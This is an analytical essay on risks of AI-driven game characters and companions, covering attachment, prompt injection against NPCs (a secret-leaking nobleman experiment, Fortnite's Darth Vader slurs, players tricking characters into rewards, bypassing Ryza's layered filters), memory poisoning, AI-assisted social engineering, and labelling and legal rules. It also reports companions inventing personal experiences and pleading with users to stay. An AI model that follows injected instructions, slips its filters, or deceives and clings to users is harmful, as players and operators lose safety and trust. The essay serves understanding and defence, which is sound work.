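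Attachment also makes a companion's memory valuable to whoever owns it. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said that, if a court approved the sale, the platform's buyer would receive user data, except data about users under 18. People who had confided in a character could not have known which company would hold their conversations.

### Relief from loneliness

Lonely people may have the most to gain from a companion. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which talking to one reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with a control group. Four weeks after the trial, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason not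 to assume that companions are inherently addictive. Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised trial in which investing in a companion took time and energy away from other people for some groups.

Some of the comfort comes from false statements. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photograph of the place. It recommended a nearby restaurant, where it claimed to have eaten with colleagues. She knew it had made up the visit, but for a moment she no longer felt alone. Another participant, who is autistic, felt understood by a companion that claimed to be autistic too, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

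Even an operator that isn't trying to sell anything can hurt users who are attached to a character. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed a companion's personality. A change of model could have the same effect in a virtual world. Players have little time to become attached to Fortnite's characters, which don't remember them between matches, but they would find it harder to lose a teammate like Ally, which does.

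Companion chatbots could probably comfort people without making it hard to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that people promised "one more thing" stayed longer than people who got an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more than the other group did.

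## Attacks on characters and through them

An operator can misuse a character by running it as designed, but anyone else must first find a way to access or influence it. The possible attacks harm different people, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Attacker | Way in | Who suffers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player | Talking to the character | The developer, bystanders, sometimes the game's economy | Incidents in released games and a small experiment |
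| A creator | Writing the persona prompt | Visitors to the creator's island | Experiments with text chatbots |
| An outsider | Hiding instructions in text that the character will read | Players who trust the character | Demonstrations on other software |
| Another player | Adding a lie or an instruction to a shared conversation or memory | Whoever talks to the character next | Predictions from how the software works |

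### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

The language model behind the guard at the gate receives the guard's persona, the state of the match, the guard's memories and the player's sentence as one sequence of tokens. Epic Games tells creators that the model takes in their facts along with the players' words before it responds. Developers can mark where the player's words begin, and AI companies train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the marks are also text in that sequence, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions.

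Older software had a similar weakness. A website might paste a visitor's name into a database command, so a visitor who typed code instead of a name could change the command. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of this attack. Programmers can prevent the database version by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as code. Language models have no equally strict separation, because they are useful only if they act on what people tell them. A guard should comply when a player asks it to speak more slowly, but not when the player tells it to abandon its orders. Both requests are instructions in plain English and differ only in meaning.

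Attacks are harder to recognize in games because characters are supposed to role-play. A bank's chatbot can refuse to pretend to be anyone, but a player's strange request to a game character may be either an attack or a good contribution to the story.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also compares prompt injection to "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone gets a program to do something that the program has permission to do but they don't.

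### A nobleman with a secret

Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, tested whether players could make a character reveal a secret despite instructions in its prompt to hide it. The character, John, was a medieval nobleman who had once belonged to a secret organisation called the Shadow Council. The researchers wrote 30 lines for a player to say. Some asked about the secret outright, some tried to win John's confidence, and others told him to ignore his instructions. Each line began a new conversation, with no memory of earlier attempts. The language model had 3.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as PUBG Ally's.

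The researchers counted three leaks in 30 attempts (10%), but a strict count would include only one, in which John said that he sought "the Shadow Council's knowledge for the good of all". The other two are debatable. In one, he accused the player of having been a member of the Council. In the other, he said he had heard whispers about the Council but admitted no connection with it.

Even a low success rate matters, because players can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

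chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A player who tries ten times has a 65% chance of success if each attempt has a 10% chance, and a 29% chance if each has a 1 in 30 chance. A real player could also build on John's earlier answers, which the experiment did not allow. Once one player succeeds and posts the secret online, everyone else can read it.

The experiment tested only one character with one secret, using a small model, so it can't establish how often characters in released games would leak secrets. It does show that telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably protect it. A leaked plot twist spoils the story, but a creator might also put a discount code or another player's details in the prompt.

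### Players who talk characters round

Some players have talked characters into giving them rewards. In the online role-playing game Where Winds Meet, a chatbot character may ask a player to hide some treasure or come back with more experience. A player who does so gains the character's friendship and occasional gifts. PCGamesN reported that players could trick these characters into treating unmet demands as met, and GamesRadar+ described players collecting side-quest rewards this way.

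It is debatable whether this counts as an attack, since players in Epic's tournament example are meant to convince the guard. The Where Winds Meet characters, however, accepted claims about the game world that the game's own code could have checked, such as that a player had hidden some treasure. The trick does little harm if the gifts are trinkets, but it would cost someone money if players could sell the gifts for real money.

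Players wanted to hear Fortnite's Darth Vader swear, though he had no treasure to give them. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the character went live at 7 a.m. US Eastern time on 16 May 2025. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at him and he repeated the word while telling her off for it. Forty minutes later, another player posted a clip of Vader using homophobic slurs after a question that sounded harmless.

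Neither player needed technical skill. Vader's rebuke to Loserfruit was in character, which shows that a model can stick to its persona and still break the operator's rules.

Epic responded with hotfixes, small changes that a company can make without waiting for the next full update. It said it had released one within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic as saying that, after a question had led to a slur, it changed Vader so that "he should not respond that way". These fixes repaired responses that players had already found and publicised, but players can always find other ways to lead a conversation to the same word.

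Vader answered any players near him, so people who had not provoked him could hear what he said. Parents could restrict their children's conversations with him, and players could report him. Neither measure could undo the harm to James Earl Jones's memory. His family had agreed to the artificial voice because he wanted "fans of all ages" to go on enjoying Vader, but within hours strangers were using it to produce slurs.

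Three days later, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic, according to the law firm Proskauer. The charge did not concern Vader's swearing. In its statement, the union supported the right of actors and their estates to control digital copies of the actors, but it objected that Llama had replaced human performers without telling the union or bargaining over terms.

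### Three layers around Ryza

RyzaChat: AI is a phone game in which players talk with Ryza, the heroine of the Japanese Atelier games. Soon after the game came out in Japan, its developer, SpiralAI, confirmed that players were using prompt injection to get explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. Zotomayor (2026) reported on 28 August, in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*, that others had extracted character assets and voice clips from the game's files. SpiralAI warned that both practices broke its terms of service and said it would work with the authorities on serious cases.

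Copying the files is a different sort of attack because it doesn't involve talking to Ryza, so no improvement to the language model would prevent it. A game that runs on a phone must store some of its files there, and a determined owner can usually access them. Clean voice recordings are also useful to anyone who wants to imitate the speaker.

The explicit replies are more surprising, because SpiralAI had not relied on a persona prompt alone. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, describes the protections already in place by late September:

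1. A "Game Master" AI reads the player's message first and removes inappropriate words before passing it on.
2. The AI that plays Ryza has instructions to avoid subjects unrelated to her or her world.
3. The software deletes a reply that contains inappropriate expressions.

The software also keeps inappropriate content out of Ryza's memory, so that it can't influence later conversations. Players still found ways round the screening, so SpiralAI announced that an October update would limit what they could enter, and said it was considering capping message length.

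Some people were also sharing altered or forged screenshots of SpiralAI's game, which no filter could prevent, and the company began asking platforms to remove them. Forging a conversation can be a quicker way to embarrass a character's makers than getting the character to say something embarrassing.

### Malicious creators and planted text

A character's creator does not need prompt injection, because the model already treats the persona prompt as its instructions. A malicious creator could build a friendly mascot that persuades players as Mr. Buttons does and questions them as Zhan and colleagues' chatbots do. The mascot could ask for a player's account name and then suggest "confirming" the account on a website. Current models can do both the persuading and the questioning, but the complete fraud is hypothetical.

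Epic Games forbids creators from designing personas that get around its safety systems, and can ban the accounts of those who do. In June 2025, it also clarified that creators may not mislead players anywhere on their islands (Epic Games, 2025). Read literally, this rule would prohibit a character in a murder mystery from giving a false alibi, so someone has to judge which falsehoods violate it. Epic also has to find out about them, but players who believe a character's lie have no reason to report it.

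An outsider can't edit the persona prompt and has to use other text that the character reads. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which attackers put instructions in their own input, from indirect injection, in which they plant instructions in data that the software is likely to retrieve. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* gives the example of a web browser's AI assistant summarising a page. It also cites Greshake and colleagues, who showed that attackers could manipulate applications remotely through outside content.

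If a tavern keeper character tells players the latest news from a fan website, anyone who can post on that website could try to plant instructions for the character. A character that receives only scores and positions from the game engine would give outsiders much less opportunity to do this. User names are an easy risk to overlook because they look like game data, even though strangers write them.

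Players can also affect one another through a character they share. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons in which a language model is game master for a group. If one player used prompt injection to break the rules, the story could stop making sense for everyone else. The system therefore uses a second model, a judge, to check what players enter.

A character with a lasting memory shared across players could also affect people who weren't present for the original conversation. Suppose a player tells an innkeeper that a rival steals from guild members. A model would probably rate such a serious accusation as important, so it would rank high among the innkeeper's memories. The innkeeper might then repeat it to visitors who had asked only for a room. It might even store a reflection that the rival is dishonest, without recording who said so.

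This attack is a prediction, but it requires only a shared memory and a player with a grudge. Fortnite's characters are poor targets because their memory clears after every round.

### Fraud that works by winning trust

Social engineering is fraud that works by winning trust, as when a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied a face-to-face version in which the attacker wears augmented-reality glasses, which add text and images to the wearer's view. The glasses recorded the other person's face and voice. Software combined the recording with that person's public social media posts, and a language model suggested what the attacker should say next.

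Sixty people aged 23 to 62 took turns as attacker and target in simulated coffee shops and networking events. Each had three conversations, 180 in total: one without technology, one with the glasses and a language model, and one with the full system, which also planned how to build trust in stages. After the conversation that used the full system, 93.3% said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the other person, 91.7% said the same of a text message, and 85% said they would answer a phone call.

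Bi and colleagues describe 93.3% of participants as susceptible to email phishing, but they asked people what they would do rather than sending them phishing emails. It also isn't reckless to answer a call from someone you have just had a pleasant conversation with. They report these answers only for the full system, so it is unclear how many people would have said the same after chatting without the glasses. Since everyone also played the attacker, most participants probably knew what the study was about.

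The evidence on trust has a similar weakness. Bi and colleagues report that 26.7% of people gave the highest trust rating, 5 out of 5, before the conversation, and that 76.7% gave a 4 or 5 afterwards. The first figure leaves out anyone who chose 4. Another 35% were sceptical or distrustful beforehand, so some or all of the remaining 38.3% may have chosen 4. The share who gave a 4 or 5 at the start could therefore have been between 26.7% and 65%, which would make the increase between about 12 and 50 percentage points.

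In *PhySE*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the system's average time to produce a profile from 43.3 seconds to 10.5 by training a model on social information in advance. They also replaced the fixed stages with a running estimate of the target's trust. The software moves towards a request when the estimate is high enough, and changes the subject or ends the conversation if the target seems suspicious. This is much like Rosenberg's thermostat, except that a human speaks the lines.

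*PhySE* reports 360 conversations, but it probably does not independently confirm Bi and colleagues' findings. Its 60 participants match theirs in age range, average age and numbers of men and women, so they are apparently the same people. On a five-point scale, they rated the experience only slightly higher with the new system (4.83) than with the old one (4.73).

Some of the other ratings are hard to explain. With either of its two new parts removed, the system scored about 3, no better than a conversation with no technology (3.03) and well below a basic combination of glasses and a language model (4.13).

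The two studies show that software can supply a speaker with personal, well-timed lines during a live conversation, and that the other person may enjoy it. A human did the talking in both studies, and neither showed that anyone lost money or gave away a password.

A fraudulent character in a game would have some advantages over a person in glasses, since it could talk to thousands of players at once and wait weeks before asking for anything. But people who would take a call from a new acquaintance might not take one from a shopkeeper in a game. The character would also have to get its victim to a payment page or another service, where the operator or a bank might intervene. People do sometimes act on a character's words outside the app. One man set out for a street address that Big sis Billie gave him, though no fraudster was behind that invitation.

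### What the defences leave open

The surest way to stop a character from revealing a secret is to keep the secret out of its prompt. John's creator could leave out the Shadow Council until the player finds an incriminating letter, then have ordinary code add it. Until then, no question could make him reveal it. But a murder suspect who doesn't know she is guilty can't drop subtle hints or protect a weak point in her alibi. Keeping a secret out of the prompt also doesn't help if the game stores it in a file on the player's phone.

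Limiting what a character can do reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. In Where Winds Meet, code could check whether the player had really hidden the treasure before releasing a gift. The game could also cap the number of gifts, so that a fooled character couldn't give away much. But code can't check everything. If a player has to convince a guard that they are worthy, only the model can judge the speech. These limits also don't prevent harmful speech, which was the whole problem with Vader, and they don't restrain a malicious creator who writes the code.

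Separate memories for each player would prevent the innkeeper from passing on lies about a rival. They would not protect people in the same conversation, as in *CriticaLLM*, and they would rule out a village where gossip spreads, which many players would enjoy. A compromise would be to keep what players say in private memories and let characters share only events that the game engine has recorded, such as who won yesterday's duel, so that an attacker could spread only stories about things that had happened in the game.

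Filters can catch bad messages before they reach the character or bad replies before they reach the player. Suppose each of three filters misses one bad message in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But wording that gets past one filter may also get past the next. If the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, one in 40 gets through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). These invented numbers show why Ryza's layers could be weaker than they sound. An attacker can also try prompt injection on any filter that is itself a language model, like *CriticaLLM*'s judge or Ryza's Game Master.

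Filters are also better at recognising offensive language than lies. A list of banned words won't catch a polite sentence about a discount that doesn't exist, or a friendly question about where a player lives.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* proposes a "polymorphic" prompt, whose varying form should make it harder for attackers to imitate the boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's text. This would have done little to stop players from making Vader swear, since they did it by talking to him, without imitating that boundary.

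SpiralAI's idea of capping message length has a similar gap. It would block long, elaborate prompt injections, but a short question was enough to get Vader to say a slur. Stricter limits on what players may say would stop more attacks but make the game more like the dialogue trees that conversational characters were supposed to replace.

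## Disclosure, design limits and law

Suppose a player wearing a headset visits a quest giver who lays out a shield, a rope and a lantern. Cameras in the headset show that the player's pupils widen when she looks at the lantern. The quest giver then mentions that the next cave is very dark and offers to sell her the lantern for $10 of real money.

A filter that removes offensive language wouldn't block this sales pitch, and software that masks her movements wouldn't hide her pupils. Labels, platform rules, laws and training might each help against different harms.

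### What a label could tell the player

| Fact disclosed | What the label might read | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The character is AI | "AI generates this character's replies" | Mistaking it for a person |
| Who pays | "The creator earns money if you buy the lantern" | Hidden commercial pressure |
| What the game senses | "This game is measuring your pupils" | Secret profiling |
| When a reply was adapted | "The last reply used your pupil size" | Hidden manipulation |

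None of these labels helps against an attack, because a hijacked character would keep its honest labels.

A game can truthfully label a quest giver as AI without telling the player who profits from its words or what information the software had about her. The label might even make her less careful, since some people expect machines to be objective and some confide in them more readily. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence.

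A label about sensing is more useful because it tells a user about something she can refuse, but it may not protect her if she continues. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the sensing, but there was no clear sign that they became harder to persuade.

Adaptation is the hardest fact to disclose because a language model adapts every reply to what the player has just said, so a label for all adaptation would always be on. A better rule would flag only replies for which the model received information that the player didn't knowingly give the character, such as her pupil size or last month's purchases. The game's software could apply this rule because it can record exactly what went into the prompt, even though nobody can say for certain why the model brought up a particular topic.

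### Keeping labels out of the dialogue

These disclosures can appear in the game's interface, so the quest giver doesn't have to recite them. Games already show name tags, subtitles and health bars that nobody in the story notices. An "AI" tag could sit beside the character's name, and an eye symbol could light up while the game uses eye data, like the light next to a laptop's camera. A list of adapted replies could wait until the scene is over, but if one of them was part of a sales pitch, the purchase screen should disclose it so that the player knows before buying.

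Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, warns designers that the sparkle icons many products use for AI aren't enough without accompanying text. Labels also have to stay visible, unlike the notice that Big sis Billie's first messages pushed off the screen.

A player who sincerely wants to know what she is talking to also needs a way to ask outside the story. One option is a fixed command, such as "out of character", that displays an answer written by the operator. The language model wouldn't handle the question, so it couldn't treat it as role-play.

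### Epic's rules for creators

Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) include a rule specifically for conversational characters. Creators may not design a persona to give medical or mental health guidance, or to act as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. Penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning to a permanent ban.

Epic's general rules do more to limit profiling and sales tactics. Creators may not request or gather personal information on an island, so a mascot can't ask for a player's account details. They may not suggest that an offer is discounted or about to end if it isn't, so the merchant with the invented half-price sale would break the rules. Islands also may not contain claims about real products, so a quest giver couldn't recommend a brand of running shoes for its comfort. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates the section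 on sales to November 2025, before creators had the conversation tool.

One of the sales rules is hard to apply to conversation. If an island includes a direct prompt such as "Buy now!", the creator must use a function that restricts such prompts for some players. This is easy to do for a button, but a language model could generate a prompt to buy an item at any moment, so the creator would have to prevent it from discussing sales at all.

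Epic also treats false claims about the technology as misleading. Its documentation gives the example of telling players that a conversation is being recorded or stored, which the tool can't do. Read strictly, this rule would stop a spy character in a thriller from claiming to have the player's confession on tape. The restriction is reasonable because a frightened child might believe the spy.

The rules don't specifically ban characters that plead with players to stay, unless the character is a romantic partner. Epic's documentation suggests adding a prompt for when a player tries to leave a room without pressing Mr. Buttons' button. That example is harmless comedy, but a creator could use the same technique to make a character beg players to stay whenever they try to leave.

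All of these rules bind creators. They don't restrain Epic, which wrote Darth Vader's persona itself and can change the rules when it likes.

The main safeguard for children is parental permission. A parent can allow voice and written communication with AI features across Epic's games. The Walt Disney Company announced that players needed permission to talk to Fortnite's AI Darth Vader if they were under 13 or their country's digital age of consent, whichever was higher. This requirement keeps some children away from AI characters, but parents who give permission can't inspect every Fortnite island in advance.

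Players can report a character through a menu option called "Conversational AI". Epic logs only the conversations that players report, so an investigator would have little to examine if a character had misled thousands of players without their noticing.

### Roblox, Meta and Apple

Roblox has stricter rules on labels and memory. Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* requires a notice that the player is talking to AI, shown at the start of any conversation and throughout the session. A game must carry a "Restricted" label, which bars anyone under 18, if its main purpose is open-ended conversation with an AI character. The same applies if an AI character remembers players between sessions, even if they can talk to it for only a few minutes at a time.

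By that standard, a teammate like PUBG Ally would be for adults only, while Fortnite's characters would not be restricted for their memory, because they forget everything after each round. The rule limits how much attachment and profiles can build up over time, but it does not stop a character from persuading a 12-year-old to buy something within a single session.

Roblox divides responsibility according to who supplies the model. It moderates all input to and output from its own text generator, and Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API* promised creators that they wouldn't be responsible for abusive output unless they had programmed or prompted it. Creators who connect an outside company's model are responsible for all of its output to players.

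Meta, which runs the virtual world Horizon Worlds, tells players on a help page that AI characters there "may appear similar to other characters" and that it treats background sounds as part of the conversation, even if someone speaks to the character by accident. When the characters were new, UploadVR reported that creators needed a fallback, such as scripted lines, for users under 18 or outside the United States.

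Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) classes anything an app obtains from the headset's sensors, including data about the eyes, as "Device User Data". Developers may use this data to run and improve their app, but they may not sell it or use it for marketing or advertising. They may use some other data, such as usernames, to tell players about new features, but the policy expressly excludes sensor data from that permission. On the most natural reading, a quest giver may use eye data to look back at the player but not to choose a sales pitch for her.

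The policy has a gap in how it covers conversation. Its limits on marketing don't apply to personal data that developers collect through their own apps, a separate category that includes "inputs from the end user". The sound from the microphone is clearly sensor data, but if the player tells the quest giver that she is afraid of the dark, a developer could argue that this fact belongs in the less protected category.

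The player's permission and the headset's design matter as much as the policy. Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), which covers the Quest Pro, says that an app must ask for access and then receives an estimate of where the user is looking. The app doesn't receive images of the eyes, which it could use to measure the pupils. Meta also warns that it does not control what outside apps do with the data.

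According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro headset does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple itself. A quest giver in a Vision Pro game would therefore receive no data showing that a player had looked at a lantern until she selected it. Withholding the data protects players from gaze-based profiling better than a rule against misusing it, because the protection doesn't depend on anyone catching a developer who breaks the rule.

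### The quest giver under European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets labelling rules, most of which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must make sure those people know it is AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. There are exceptions for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person and for some systems used to fight crime. The exception for obvious cases probably covers a non-human character in a single-player game, but probably not a quest giver who stands in a crowded square and looks like the players' avatars.

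Article 50 allows deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people, places or events) in evidently fictional works to be disclosed in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The chatbot duty has no such allowance for fiction, so a studio can't leave the quest giver unlabelled just because he is a character in a story.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a separate part of the article requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its preamble gives excitement as an example of an emotion. Software that takes wider pupils as a sign that the player wants the lantern would very likely qualify. The studio would have to tell players about the system, but not which replies had used it.

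The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed little of this. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the chatbot duty had no grace period. It adds that the Act doesn't make clear where an individual creator's duties begin when the AI tool belongs to someone else. This matters on Fortnite, where Epic supplies the model and a hobbyist may write the persona.

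For the lantern, the delay to the rules on high-risk AI matters more. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as assessing and managing risks. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new start date for these systems as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation outright. A case must meet all of these conditions:

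1. The system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. These materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Secretly reading the player's pupils might meet the first condition. The next two would be hard to prove, because she may have wanted a lantern anyway. A single $10 purchase would almost certainly not meet the last condition, significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the system had learned to spot compulsive buyers and had taken thousands of dollars from one of them. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but that ban requires significant harm too, so it would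 probably not cover a child who loses $10.

Consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader may not hide the commercial purpose of a message if doing so is likely to affect a purchase. The lantern's price tag makes that purpose fairly plain, but a secretly sponsored recommendation would hide it. The directive also bans direct appeals to children to buy advertised products.

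The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires the studio to have a legal basis for using the player's pupil data and to tell her the purpose. If the purpose is to choose a sales pitch, "improving your experience" would be a poor description of it. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone, and using either usually requires explicit consent. Pupil size used only to sell lanterns may be neither, but it would become health data if the software used it to infer an illness. In any case, the player has the right to object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the studio must then stop using it for that purpose.

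### California and China

California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly labels the bot as a bot is not liable. A quest-giving character labelled "AI" could therefore track a player's pupils without breaking this law. The law may not cover such characters at all, because it defines a bot as an automated online account, and a character built into the virtual world doesn't necessarily have an account.

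California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers humanlike systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

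SB 243 exempts video game characters only if they stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated subjects. A scripted NPC qualifies easily. A language model can discuss almost anything unless it is filtered, so a studio's exemption may depend on how well its filters work. The law might apply to a quest giver that remembers a player's divorce and asks how she is coping, but not to one that talks only about the game's caves and lanterns. It doesn't restrict either character's use of data about the player's pupils.

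In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. It would also prohibit companions from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover many of the clingy messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps sending when users said goodbye.

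The Chinese draft also comes closer than Article 5 to banning the lantern pitch. It would forbid providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, even without significant harm. But someone would have to decide whether buying a $10 lantern for a dark cave is unreasonable, and whether a quest giver who sells equipment is offering emotional interaction. The final wording could differ.

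### Training players to resist

Training could help players even where rules are weak or unenforced. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose replies a scoring system prefers. Some examples show how a model can persuade people with emotional appeals and personal details.

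In December 2025, 274 American adults either took the LLMimic tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion (odds ratio 0.58). If the chatbot persuaded 50 in 100 people after the video, it would persuade about 37 in 100 after the tutorial. The confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

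Participants knew they would not lose real money. They met the chatbot right after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. Unlike the video, the tutorial was interactive and dealt with persuasion, so the comparison can't show which of these features helped. Higher scores on a test of AI literacy did not explain the result.

LLMimic made people harder to persuade in general, including by the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation, but see signs of better judgement in the hotel task, where trained people rated the chatbot as more truthful than untrained people did (6.17 vs 5.31 out of 7). That reading is generous, because when the researchers classified the chatbots' sentences, they found that the hotel chatbot used biased information and claims of scarcity more than the one that asked for money without a cause. Training may have made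 people warier of open requests for money and more trusting of a polished sales pitch. The quest giver with the lantern is much more like the hotel chatbot.

*Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game that teaches by making the player the attacker. An AI called Aegis guards an abandoned laboratory. The player pretends to be its missing chief scientist, passes a security check and coaxes out passwords, surveillance logs and private messages. The study's 22 participants told stories to Aegis and built emotional rapport with it. Afterwards they connected the game with phishing and impersonation, and said they intended to share less personal information with AI systems.

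The study relied on interviews and on what players typed during the game. It did not test whether players later shared less personal information, which people often fail to do despite good intentions. It's also unclear how well deceiving a machine prepares players to notice when one is deceiving them. The game does give them practice in persuading characters, which they could use on other characters that guard treasure.

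### What regulation would cost

Rules can damage fiction. Epic allows romantic themes on its islands but not a conversational character who plays a romantic partner, so a creator can script a love story but can't let players court a character in their own words. That is a loss for adults, even if it makes sense in a game with so many children. Labels do much less damage, because they can stay in the interface while the quest giver remains a mysterious old man. Rules that apply to real money and sensor data also still let characters lie within the story, as a murderer might about an alibi.

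Small creators would find the law harder to follow than large studios. A student who builds islands at weekends probably can't work out whether a quest giver is an emotion recognition system, as a company with lawyers can. The best answer is to give each duty to whoever controls the part of the system it applies to. The operator can build the AI label, the purchase screen and the permission for sensors into its tools, so that a creator who doesn't change them has little more to do. A creator who adds an outside model or a new kind of sensing would take on the extra duties. The drawback is that this gives more power over creators to operators, which also have their own products to sell.

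Another objection is that there is little evidence of harm. Nobody has shown that tracking customers' pupils helps a virtual merchant sell more lanterns, and a broad ban on adaptation would also apply to a virtual teacher who slows down when a student looks confused. This is a good argument against licensing every conversational character, but a weaker one against keeping sensor data out of sales, because merchants can sell without it. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because the companies that hold most of the data have little reason to publish it.

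More disclosure may also lead players to read less of it. Someone who has already dismissed three notices will probably dismiss the one about pupil tracking too. Apple's approach protects even these players, because the headset never shares the data. But without that data, a character can't detect when a player makes eye contact.
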